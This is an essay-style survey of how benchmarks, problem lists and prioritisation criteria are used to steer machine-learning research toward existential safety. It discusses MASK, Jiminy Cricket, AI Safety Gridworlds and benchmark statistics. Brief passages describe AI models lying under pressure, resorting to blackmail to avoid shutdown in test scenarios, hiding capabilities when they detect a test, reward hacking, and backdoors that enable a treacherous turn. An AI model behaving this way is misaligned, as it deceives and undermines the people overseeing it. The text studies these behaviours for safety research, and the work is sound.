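# Benchmarks as a way to direct AI research toward existential safety

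## What a benchmark is, and what existential safety asks of one

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many research groups use to compare their models or methods. Benchmarks became popular in the field in the late 1980s. Most of them measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do in general, such as recognising the object in a photograph, translating a sentence or solving an algebra problem. Since about 2021, some researchers who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster have built benchmarks, published lists of open problems and offered prizes, hoping to draw other machine-learning researchers toward work that might prevent it.

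### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way of comparing methods. Later reviewers have built on this definition. Because it requires adoption by a community, a test that one company runs privately on its own models is not yet a benchmark in this sense, even if it is an excellent test.

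Suppose a university group wants to know whether language models will tell a user when they cannot answer a question. The group writes 1,000 tasks, each made of a one-page document and a question about it. The document contains the answer in half of the tasks, and in the rest the correct response is to tell the user that it doesn't. The scoring rule gives one point for a response that matches the answer key and zero otherwise, and the final score is the percentage of points won.

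The group then publishes 800 items with their answers, so that anyone can train a model on them, and keeps 200 private as held-out test data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a test dataset as one that is distinct from the training data and is used to judge how well a model generalises. The separation matters because a model could memorise the 800 published answers, so a high score on those items would be evidence of little besides memory.

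Of the 200 held-out items, 100 have an answer in the document. Model A answers 90 of these correctly, and on the other 100 it reports 50 times that the answer is missing, so it scores 140 out of 200, or 70%. Model B answers only 60 correctly but reports a missing answer 80 times, so it also scores 70%, although it is worse at reading and much more candid. (A model that replied to every question that the answer was missing would score 50%.) By adding the two halves together, the group has given reading and candour equal weight, perhaps without realising it.

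The last part is the leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. In the usual machine-learning competition, according to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), every team has full access to the training set and can submit models repeatedly, and the leaderboard shows each team's best result so far on data that the team cannot see. In practice, the test data is often public. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that statisticians prescribed keeping test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. This did surprisingly little damage for years, but it matters more now that developers train language models on huge crawls of the web, because a model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, before anyone scores it.

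### How a score becomes a contest

A benchmark creates competition between research groups without anyone having to organise it. Once one group publishes a score of 70%, the next group to propose a method has an obvious score to beat, and reviewers can ask whether it did. The model with the best score becomes the "state of the art", and if a paper improves on that score, the improvement is a ready-made reason to publish it.

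Raji and colleagues trace this arrangement to the Common Task Framework, which spread through research on speech recognition and machine translation from the 1980s with sponsorship from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and data from IBM. The framework had a public training set, a group of enrolled competitors and a referee who scored their entries. It was attractive partly because it was fast. Researchers who had once received new results about twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour, and small improvements added up even when breakthroughs were rare. Scores later reached people well outside research. Hardt notes that technology executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

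Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, criticize benchmarks as a guide to how deployed systems behave, but accept that leaderboards have been effective at getting AI researchers to pursue shared directions. Safety researchers would like to use this effect. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, open with a remark by the computer scientist David Patterson: "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field." Benchmarks can also absorb a great deal of effort without benefiting anyone outside the contest. Raji and colleagues recall a complaint by the researcher Kiri Wagstaff that many people had competed to build the best classifier for two popular old datasets, one of irises and one of mushrooms, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

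A hill-climbing benchmark is one whose score researchers are supposed to raise, such as the invented test of candour. A diagnostic benchmark is meant to show whether a model has reached some level, and nobody is supposed to optimise for it. For example, a set of tasks that tests whether an AI agent can copy itself onto outside servers is diagnostic, and a rising score is a warning. The difference lies in how people use the tasks, so a diagnostic benchmark can lose its value if developers begin to train against it. The proposal to steer research with scores is almost entirely about hill-climbing benchmarks.

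### What existential safety covers

Existential safety is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The idea of lost prospects goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in a 2002 essay defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition is needlessly strict, since it excludes a worldwide disaster that causes mass suffering but that humanity survives.

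Critch and Krueger (2020) chose a slightly different scope in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They considered only extinction, because it is a fairly concrete outcome and almost everyone agrees it would be bad. Critch soon widened the scope again in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which includes any risk comparable to extinction in moral significance.

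All of these definitions exclude most of the harms that people now associate with AI. A chatbot that produces insults, or a hiring system that favours one group of applicants, does harm that society can notice and correct. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles, or racial discrimination in software that predicts reoffending, counts as existential safety research only as part of a coherent plan to apply the work to existential risk. The same condition applies to making AI systems more competent in general. However, the institute's list of work that does count includes developing benchmarks that make it easier for other researchers to work on the important problems.

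The boundary is less clear in practice. Critch scored research areas out of ten for how much they help existential safety, and he calls the scores entirely subjective. Fairness in machine learning received a 6, because he thinks it shows that society can make demands of AI developers and have them met. Research on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which sounds much more like safety, received a 1. Researchers also do not always state a paper's purpose. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists research problems for academics. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote it, later explained with colleagues that a paper discussing existential risk at length would have put off many academic readers.

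Work on today's models can contribute to existential safety, because a method that controls them might also control far more powerful ones. But Critch and Krueger warn that a technique could work well now, fail on stronger systems, and create a false sense of security in the meantime. A benchmark run on today's models cannot by itself show which of these will happen.

### Scoring something that has never happened

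Safety testing in other fields relies heavily on failures that have already occurred. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a database of adverse reactions to vaccines, which helped reveal cases of heart inflammation (myocarditis) after COVID-19 vaccination. The discovery led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Engineers and doctors can compare what a test predicted with what happened to people and then improve the test.

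Existential safety has no such record to learn from. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom describes the dangers that humanity is now creating for itself as "threats we have no track record of surviving", and no one would be left to learn from a human extinction. Researchers also can't safely stage such an event, because an experiment in which an AI system was actually able and free to take control from humanity would itself be the danger they wanted to avoid.

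Every test in this area scores a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. Researchers may give a model a fictional company's email and count how often it resorts to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, or count how often it refuses a dangerous request. Getting from such a count to a statement about catastrophe requires inferring from the fictional case to real use, from this model to its more capable successors, and from a single bad act to an irreversible loss of control. Even for ordinary harms, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does, as Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

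Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term from psychologists, who met a version of this problem when they began to test for things like personality that no one can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) separates the property from the task and the metric that represent it. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark can go wrong in any of the three. In the paper's review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the score measured the intended property.

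The invented test of candour has the same weakness. If a new version of Model A finds 98 answers, up from 90, but still admits that an answer is missing only 50 times out of 100, its score rises from 70% to 74%. A developer could report this as progress in honesty, even though only the model's reading improved.

The evidence is thinner still for properties that bear on existential risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. It rated each study on construct validity, coverage of the whole property, and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). No study earned the top rating for external validity. Some of the reasons are mundane. Lynch and colleagues tested 16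 models in scenarios where the model faced being shut down and could keep pursuing its goal only through a harmful act. A harmful response might therefore show a drive for self-preservation, or just a model solving the problem it was given. Two studies of self-replication had opposing results, and neither showed an AI system sustaining copies of itself, without human help, against realistic obstacles.

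The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The difficulty of measurement will stay relevant for longer. Uuk and colleagues think that responsible research may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. They also left out one standard check, comparing a new test with an established one, because none of the eight properties has an established test.

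A model that can tell it is being tested may hide what it is able to do, or behave better than it would elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability, called evaluation awareness, as a growing obstacle to safety testing. Researchers learned to trust benchmarks by testing image classifiers, which did not have this problem.

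Pressure to raise the score makes these problems worse. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Suppose the unanswerable questions in the candour test are worded a little more vaguely than the others. A developer who trains a model to do well on the test may end up with one that scores 95% by spotting vague wording but is no more candid with its users than before.

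Researchers who care about existential safety have drawn four conclusions about what to do with benchmarks. Some want to steer the field with metrics, expecting researchers to compete on a safety score as they do on any other. Ren and colleagues would score only what growing capability does not already improve, since otherwise a developer can pass off a more capable model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing. A third approach is to train a known fault, such as a hidden goal, into a test model and score how well people or AI systems find or remove it, so that there is a right answer, at least in the experiment. A fourth group holds that nobody yet understands these systems well enough to know what to score, so understanding has to come before metrics. These researchers disagree about whether benchmarks influence what researchers work on, what existing safety scores measure, what happens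 when people optimise such a score hard, and whether benchmarks that safety groups build speed up the capabilities those groups are worried about.

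## The case for steering the field with metrics

The best-known advocates of steering the field with metrics are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and worked on MMLU and several other benchmarks, and Thomas Woodside, the center's first employee. With Woodside's help, Hendrycks wrote the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, a short guide to building benchmarks that others will want to use. In 2022 they also published the broader strategy behind the guide, called Pragmatic AI Safety, which they meant to be pursued alongside other kinds of safety research.

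### Why effort should follow a metric

Hendrycks and Woodside start from the view that deep learning is closer to engineering than to mathematics, because theory rarely predicts which change to a model will help. Researchers try many changes and keep the ones that work, which requires a score that reflects small improvements. In computer vision, very able people spent years treating object recognition as an applied mathematics problem without solving it. Progress came from tinkering with networks trained on large collections of labelled images.

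Datasets also tend to outlast methods. A new technique can make most of the older ones in its area useless, as happened in language processing after Google released the model BERT. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that still mattered in 2022, but could have built a dataset that people were still using, or trained students who had since become professors.

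The existing safety community is too small for the amount of work that advocates of this approach have in mind. Hendrycks went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's largest conferences, and judged about 2% to be related to safety. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that over a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety problems. He reasoned that safe systems will need many small improvements, more than a few people deeply worried about extinction can produce. He also expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and developers more willing to adopt them.

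Hendrycks does not expect to recruit AI researchers by arguing about extinction. In 2022 he and Woodside reported that many researchers rolled their eyes at the subject and that discussing human-level AI was barely respectable. They had no recent survey, and attitudes may be quite different now. They thought higher pay would not work either, since many of the best researchers had already turned down industry salaries to stay at universities. In their experience, researchers want an interesting problem and some prestige for solving it, so Hendrycks proposed to offer them both.

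Benchmarks are well suited to directing research toward existential safety. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, graduate students at top universities publish a median of two papers as lead author at leading conferences in five or six years. A clearly defined problem with working code and plenty of room for improvement is therefore valuable to them, whatever they believe about the future. Someone worried about extinction has to turn that worry into a problem only once, and thousands of others can then work on it without sharing the worry.

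The last step, in which a metric attracts research effort, is the least secure. Duan (2022) supports the strategy in *Race to the Top* but doubts that a benchmark can persuade anyone that a problem matters. Duan thinks a benchmark helps most when a group of researchers already talks about the problem but has only anecdotes to go on. SafeLife, a safety benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, attracted few submissions and had little influence.

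### Competition between laboratories

Duan's own argument is mainly about companies. AI laboratories want to build impressive systems and, to varying degrees, safe ones. If customers and journalists judge a model only by its reasoning and coding scores, a company loses some prestige for every month it spends on safety. A safety benchmark that everyone accepted would make safety impressive too, and laboratories would have a selfish reason to compete on it. Duan calls this competition a race to the top.

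Such a benchmark could also change research norms, because reviewers come to expect results on an established test, and funding follows. Researchers readily compete over scores across borders, and Duan sees this competition as one of the few ways to influence AI research in China, because a shared technical problem is less political than a treaty or a foreign company's code of practice. A benchmark would also help auditors and regulators, because an auditor who only reviews a company's procedures has wide discretion, which is dangerous if the auditor is incompetent or has something to gain from a lenient verdict.

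Duan cites as a precedent a safety contest among Finnish construction companies, in which inspectors visited building sites without warning and scored them. More than 70% of sites took part, and the contest prevented an estimated 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year. The case is encouraging, but AI researchers cannot check their scores as the organisers could, by counting injuries to see whether sites with good scores were safer.

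Duan doesn't expect laboratories to produce good benchmarks on their own. A company has little reason to publish a test that makes its own model look bad, and it may promote one on which it already leads. Academics, or several laboratories together, would be more credible hosts. Building a benchmark need not be expensive. Duan roughly estimates that a modern one with about 1,000 examples would require $30,000 and less than a year's work by two or three researchers.

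Duan holds that even competition on a bad safety benchmark is probably better than none. Critics can find fault with a published test more easily than with a vague promise to follow best practice, and a company that has competed on the wrong score has at least hired safety staff and built up some expertise. But Duan also describes how a bad benchmark could cause harm. A crude honesty test might catch only obvious dishonesty and so favour models that are good at hiding it, and people might then trust those models more.

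### The rules for building one

Most benchmarks attract few users because, according to Hendrycks and Woodside, the qualities a benchmark needs multiply rather than add. They list ease of use, cost of evaluation, connection with a real problem, tractability, difficulty to game and the feasibility of finding better methods. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1. A benchmark that scores 0.9 on all six has a product of 0.53. If one score drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.06, even though the average is still 0.77. Popular benchmarks then attract more users, because researchers prefer the test on which they can compare themselves with the most people. The Center for AI Safety gives no data for this model, which seems to be based on experience, but it explains why the guide covers small practical matters at such length.

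It advises using enough test items to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which in practice means at least a few thousand. Most progress comes from small improvements, and researchers can't build on them if they can't detect them.

A test needs so many items because of sampling error. Its items are a sample of those its designers could have written, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for items marked right or wrong as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of items. For a model that scores 70% on 200 items, as in the invented test of candour, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 64% to 76%, so a one-point gain, which is two more right answers, can't be distinguished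 from sampling error. With 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.65 points and the interval runs from 68.7% to 71.3%.

Even a benchmark with 5,000 items may be too small to detect a one-point gain. When two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about as large as that of a single score, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). At 70% accuracy on 5,000 items, a gap would therefore have to exceed roughly 1.3 points to be statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, also finds that many 2-point gaps on a few thousand items are within the noise. Miller calculates that, under fairly favourable assumptions, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The required number of questions is inversely proportional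 to the square of the difference, so detecting a 1-point difference would take about 8,700.

Researchers can detect smaller differences between models on a small test by having each model answer every question several times, averaging the results, and comparing models question by question. Wang estimates that this reduces the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, from 11 points to between 2 and 4. This matters for safety because tests of AI agents tend to be small. Leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and one that Wang mentions has fewer than 100.

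Several other rules are meant to make results easy to understand. The Center for AI Safety recommends a standard metric such as accuracy, because few people could say what a cross-entropy loss of 1.8 means (cross-entropy reflects how much probability a model gave to the right answer). The metric should have a clear floor and ceiling, ideally with scores for random guessing and for humans, because researchers avoid a benchmark if scores on it may already have reached their limit. There should also be one headline number. Some designers refuse to average across different subcategories, but the center's guide calls that refusal a very bad idea, because people can't remember a dozen subtly different scores and many won't want to report eight.

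A new benchmark's starting score should be low. If models already get 90%, researchers will assume little of the problem is left, so designers should cut the parts that current systems have solved. The paper introducing the benchmark should also include a simple baseline and a modified method that beats it, as evidence that progress is possible.

Barriers to entry can be mundane. Few researchers know language, vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) well enough to use a benchmark that combines them. Poor documentation drives people away, and some industry laboratories ban widely used software packages for security reasons. Human judges are also a barrier, because they cost money and academics need an ethics board's approval to use them. The guide's deeper objection is that designers who need people to judge a model's performance don't yet have a well-formed idea of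 what good performance is.

The guide also advises against frequent updates, which make it impossible to compare this year's score with last year's. It recommends many sources of variation, such as different writers, environments or kinds of attack, so that a model can't do well by exploiting a single pattern. A program that fills random numbers into a template can generate endless mathematics problems, but they vary much less than word problems written by hand. Similar items also add less statistical precision, so a designer can't reach a few thousand useful items by writing ten versions of each one. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller allowed for the overlap between questions on the same passage, the standard error tripled.

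### From a worry to a number

The center has put many of these rules into practice in MASK, a test of honesty that it built with the data company Scale AI. The test addresses the worry that AI systems may learn to lie to people in pursuit of their goals. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this worry into a percentage, and each stage of the work left something out.

They first defined a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. This definition separates lying from ordinary error, which many earlier honesty tests did not do. It also excludes deception by silence, since a model that withholds an important fact has stated nothing false.

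A model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so the benchmark infers them from consistency. It tests each fact with three neutral questions, adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. This is a sensible way to tell a lie from a mistake, but a model that told the same lie every time, with or without pressure, would be classed as honest and misinformed. This gap matters for existential safety because a system with a long-term reason to deceive people might behave this way.

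The dataset has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each contains a proposition, the true answer, the neutral questions and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to lie. For example, one proposition concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would prefer another figure. People wrote these prompts, and they avoided names like "ABC Company" that could show a model it was being tested. They also used only verifiable facts, so the benchmark doesn't cover lies about matters of opinion or about what a model intends to do. The intent to mislead is built into the situation, and nobody checks for it separately.

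Next, a language model records the answer each response gives to the proposition, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the belief. This avoids human judges but is somewhat less accurate. On 150 examples, the automated results matched the team's hand labels 86.4% of the time.

The final honesty score is one minus the proportion of examples on which the model lies. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent belief, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Ren and colleagues report evasions separately, but the headline score alone doesn't distinguish a model that answers truthfully from one that evades.

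The first results left plenty of room for improvement, as the guide recommends. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Accuracy on the same facts rose with the computing power used in training, but honesty did not, so the benchmark seems to measure honesty separately from accuracy. With 1,500 examples, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is too large to rank close scores such as GPT-4o's 44.5% and GPT-4.5's 43.5%.

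A score that combines several kinds of wrongdoing loses more information. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) worried that agents trained to maximise reward would cause harm wherever the reward ignored it. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventure games from the 1980s and marking every morally significant event. Each label recorded whether the act was good or bad, whether it affected the agent or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder was rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1.

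The Immorality score adds up the seriousness of an agent's bad acts toward others. Two murders therefore count the same as three thefts, which few people would accept as a moral judgement, and rescuing someone offsets neither. The labels also ignore justification, so stealing medicine for a dying man would count like any other theft. An agent that gets stuck in the first room has little opportunity to do wrong, so Hendrycks and colleagues also divide the score by progress through the game. The annotation was very careful, and the team made most of the questionable choices when turning the labels into a total. None of the labels was specifically about gaining power, which MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, later scored in text games.

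### Do the rules serve the aim?

The rules are good advice for making a benchmark popular, but a popular benchmark does not necessarily reduce existential risk. The multiplication model obscures this distinction a little. A benchmark's value may be the product of all six qualities, but only some of them limit how many people use it. Researchers soon give up on a benchmark with confusing code, but they may keep using one with little connection to a real problem, as they did for years with the iris and mushroom datasets. A safety benchmark can therefore be convenient and competitive but have almost no bearing on existential risk.

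Some of the rules make this more likely. The rule against human judges favours failures that a program can recognise, such as a false statement about a published statistic. It excludes much of what a worried person would most like to know, for example whether a model's plan for overseeing its successors is sound. Hendrycks and Woodside could reply that such a problem isn't ready for a benchmark, since they advise researchers to keep a list of ideas and wait until an advance makes one feasible. But if effort follows metrics, researchers will put little effort into the problems on that list, however important they are.

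The guide's advice on data has a similar effect. It suggests that an idea may not be very good if the internet contains nothing relevant to it. This test is reasonable for a benchmark of translation or image recognition, but poor for dangers that have not happened yet, since people have had no occasion to write about them.

A single number hides trade-offs, such as the one between reading and candour in the invented test. The rule against updating is harder to judge. A fixed test lets researchers compare results over time, but its questions may end up in developers' training data, and the dangers may change. Duan would rather have people continually write new questions designed to make the latest models fail. Duan recognises that this makes scores harder to compare, and suggests making tests very difficult from the start.

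Hendrycks and Woodside accept that researchers can game any benchmark, so they argue that benchmarks need continual upkeep. Peer reviewers may reject a method that exploits a quirk of the test, but they sometimes don't know enough to do so. People who care about the problem therefore have to stay in the area and publish strong work on the benchmark, so that gamed results have less influence. They also say that solving a benchmark doesn't solve the underlying problem. When scores approach the ceiling, somebody should build a new test that exposes what the old one missed. On this view, each benchmark can stay fixed and only has to be right for a while, because the field moves from one to the next.

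This is a fair answer to the complaint about updating, and it partly answers the other complaints, since a second benchmark can measure what the first left out. But it brings back the shortage of people that the strategy was supposed to overcome. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that research can drift when the people doing it don't share its original purpose, and they make researchers and funders who worry about extinction responsible for keeping it relevant. A few maintainers can perhaps do this for the work of thousands, but they would need a way to notice when a score has stopped tracking the danger. With MASK, that would include detecting a model that tells the same lie whether or not it is pressured to.

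## How safety problems are picked: problem lists, criteria and prizes

Researchers have to decide what problem a safety benchmark should measure before they can build it. The idea that AI could be catastrophic is too general for a graduate student to work on directly, so researchers published several lists of more specific problems between 2016 and 2021. The lists differ in how researchers chose the problems, which readers they addressed, and how openly they mentioned extinction.

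### From a feared disaster to a testable problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five problems that can lead to accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It groups them by where the design goes wrong. A designer may give a system the wrong objective, which can lead to harmful side effects or to reward hacking, where the system finds a way to earn its reward without doing the job. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong if the system tries something dangerous while exploring or meets conditions unlike those it trained in. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase, cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

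*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* chose problems that researchers could experiment on immediately and that were relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. It was written for machine-learning researchers and deliberately set aside extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents, which it argued led to imprecise speculation. But it predicted that the same problems would become more important as AI systems gained autonomy. Its example of a robot breaking a vase is relevant to existential safety only if that prediction is right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems to real cases, which shows that those three occur in practice but doesn't connect them to extinction.

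Side effects show how much a worry can change when it is turned into a test. The worry is that a powerful system with a narrow goal will damage whatever the goal leaves out. Amodei and colleagues reduced this to a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. The designer could penalise breaking the vase, but nobody can list every object a robot might break. They considered penalising any change to the surroundings, but the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing things. Penalising the agent's influence over its environment fails too, at least under one standard mathematical measure. Under that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can only press the button or leave it alone.

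A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned side effects and seven other problems into small games, each played on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In the side-effects game, a box blocks the agent's direct path to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for the two main routes. Pushing the box straight down into a corner, where it gets stuck, earns 45 points. Pushing it sideways takes two more steps and earns 43. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for a box stuck in a corner, so the direct route scores 35 and the careful one still scores 43.

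The hidden score represents what the designer actually wants. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, which learned to earn the visible reward well but did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from that reward. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to handle the problem. The method works because the designer of a toy world knows the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that each hidden score is tailored to one game and may not carry over to another version of the same problem.

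They were more open about their purpose than Amodei and colleagues had been, and said they had chosen the problems with very powerful agents in mind. But they left out scalable oversight, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and problems involving several agents because these were harder to express as gridworlds, though they considered them no less important.

Researchers were still using the games in 2026, long after the original algorithms had gone out of date. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave language models text versions of the grids without mentioning the goal or the safety problem, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also recast five of the problems as office work, such as moving a database. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that datasets outlast methods, but it also means that an omission made for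 convenience in 2017 can last as long as the games are used.

### How openly to mention extinction

Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They wrote theirs for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, so they did not try to show that extinction was likely. They first described ways it might happen. For example, nobody might notice that a powerful system's goals were wrong, competing developers might neglect safety, or people might come to depend on machines so heavily that they could no longer look after themselves. Then they looked for research that could help.

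Critch and Krueger listed 29 research directions without ranking them. A direction qualified if someone could use it in some way to improve existential safety. They didn't exclude work with possible harmful effects, because if they had, "the result would have been a very empty document", but they discussed the possible harms of each direction separately. They deliberately covered a wide range, from one person directing one AI system to many people directing many systems. Because the list is so broad and unranked, it gives researchers little help in choosing between directions. Some of the directions would suit a benchmark. For example, if a model reports its confidence, a program can check whether events it rated 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It is much harder to imagine a score for whether a society of interacting AI systems leaves room for humans.

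Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, returned to a general audience of technical researchers. Two of the four, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list. They concentrated on problems that greater capabilities could be expected to make worse, or that would otherwise become harder during the decade, and on work that could start within a few years. They arranged the problems under four headings:

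- Robustness covers systems that can withstand attackers and very unusual events.
- Monitoring covers the detection of misuse and of unexpected behaviour in models.
- Alignment covers models that represent human values, including values that are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety covers the use of machine learning against dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor political decisions.

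*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that monitoring and systemic safety gave this list a wider scope than the one from 2016.

Hendrycks and colleagues defined their subject as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", a phrase that can include extinction without naming it. They illustrated the need for safety work with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Hendrycks left a full discussion of extinction out of the paper because it was meant for academic readers. He later covered many of the same problems in a post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, for people who already worried about extinction.

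The difference is clear in how they treat backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only in particular circumstances. The paper's example is a face-recognition system that guards a building and lets in anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. In the post, backdoors are a way to study a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until humans can no longer correct it. The paper does discuss models that might deceive the people monitoring them, so it didn't hide the concern altogether. But someone who had only the jewellery example in mind could build an excellent detector for tampered training data and consider the problem solved. They would have little reason to ask whether the detector could find a deceptive plan that nobody had planted.

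### Ranking the problems

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) rank problems by three criteria meant to show where one more researcher would do the most good. Importance is how much risk substantial progress would remove, and is higher for problems that affect many possible routes to extinction. Neglectedness is how much researchers have overlooked the problem, perhaps because it lies outside their skills or doesn't seem respectable. Tractability is how much progress more resources would probably bring. They also want safety researchers to avoid improving models' general capabilities. For each problem in his post, Hendrycks therefore considers how much general progress in AI would help with it, and how far work on it would speed up that progress.

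The paper gives twelve problems between one and three dots on each of the three main criteria. Most receive full marks for importance, so the ranking depends mostly on the other two criteria. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't combine the ratings, but multiplying the dots puts honesty, aversion to power, moral decision-making and cyberdefence first, with 18 each. Transparency, which includes interpretability, comes last with 3, because it was already well funded and had made little progress. They call the ratings rough estimates and expect them to change as research continues.

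Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more likely to be tractable if it already has measurable benchmarks on which researchers are making progress. Such progress is reasonable evidence of tractability, but a problem can then get a low rating because nobody has built a benchmark for it, and the low rating gives people a reason not to build one.

Anomaly detection, for example, means getting a system to detect inputs or behaviour unlike anything it has met before. It receives three dots for importance because a good detector could warn of many dangers, including a model gaming its objective, a person misusing it, or a new goal emerging during training. It gets two for neglectedness. Many people work on it, but according to the post, its most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, compared with more than 10,000 for a paper on resisting adversarial attacks. It also gets two for tractability,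 because the problem is measurable but progress has been slow. In 2021, detectors for large images still couldn't reliably recognise random noise as new. Work on it seems to have little effect on capabilities, since most methods try to extract a better warning signal from a finished model.

The post also lists objections to working on anomaly detection. A warning is useless if it comes after the system has become unstoppable, and detecting a dangerous system doesn't make it less dangerous. Another difficulty with all of these ratings is that importance is judged for the whole problem, assuming researchers make substantial progress on it, while a benchmark covers only a small part. A program that flags a photograph of an unfamiliar animal may have little in common with one that detects that an AI agent has acquired a new goal. The three-dot rating is mostly for the second program, but the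 first is much easier to score.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a partial remedy for this, a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet that researchers can fill in about their own work. One question asks for a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Another asks how the work might speed up capabilities or bring dangers closer. In their sample answers for Jiminy Cricket, the benchmark built on text adventure games, they concede that the games offer few opportunities to seek power. They also concede that the team made a language model run more efficiently to finish its experiments, which contributes to capabilities research.

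But the questionnaire is easy to pass. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to demand a direct path from research to a prevented disaster, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or expensive safety features. They are right about accidents, but their sample sheet for a method of resisting adversarial attacks counts "field-building through creating a metric" as a benefit to safety culture. By that standard, almost any safety benchmark would count as reducing existential risk, because it provides a metric.

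### The benchmark prizes

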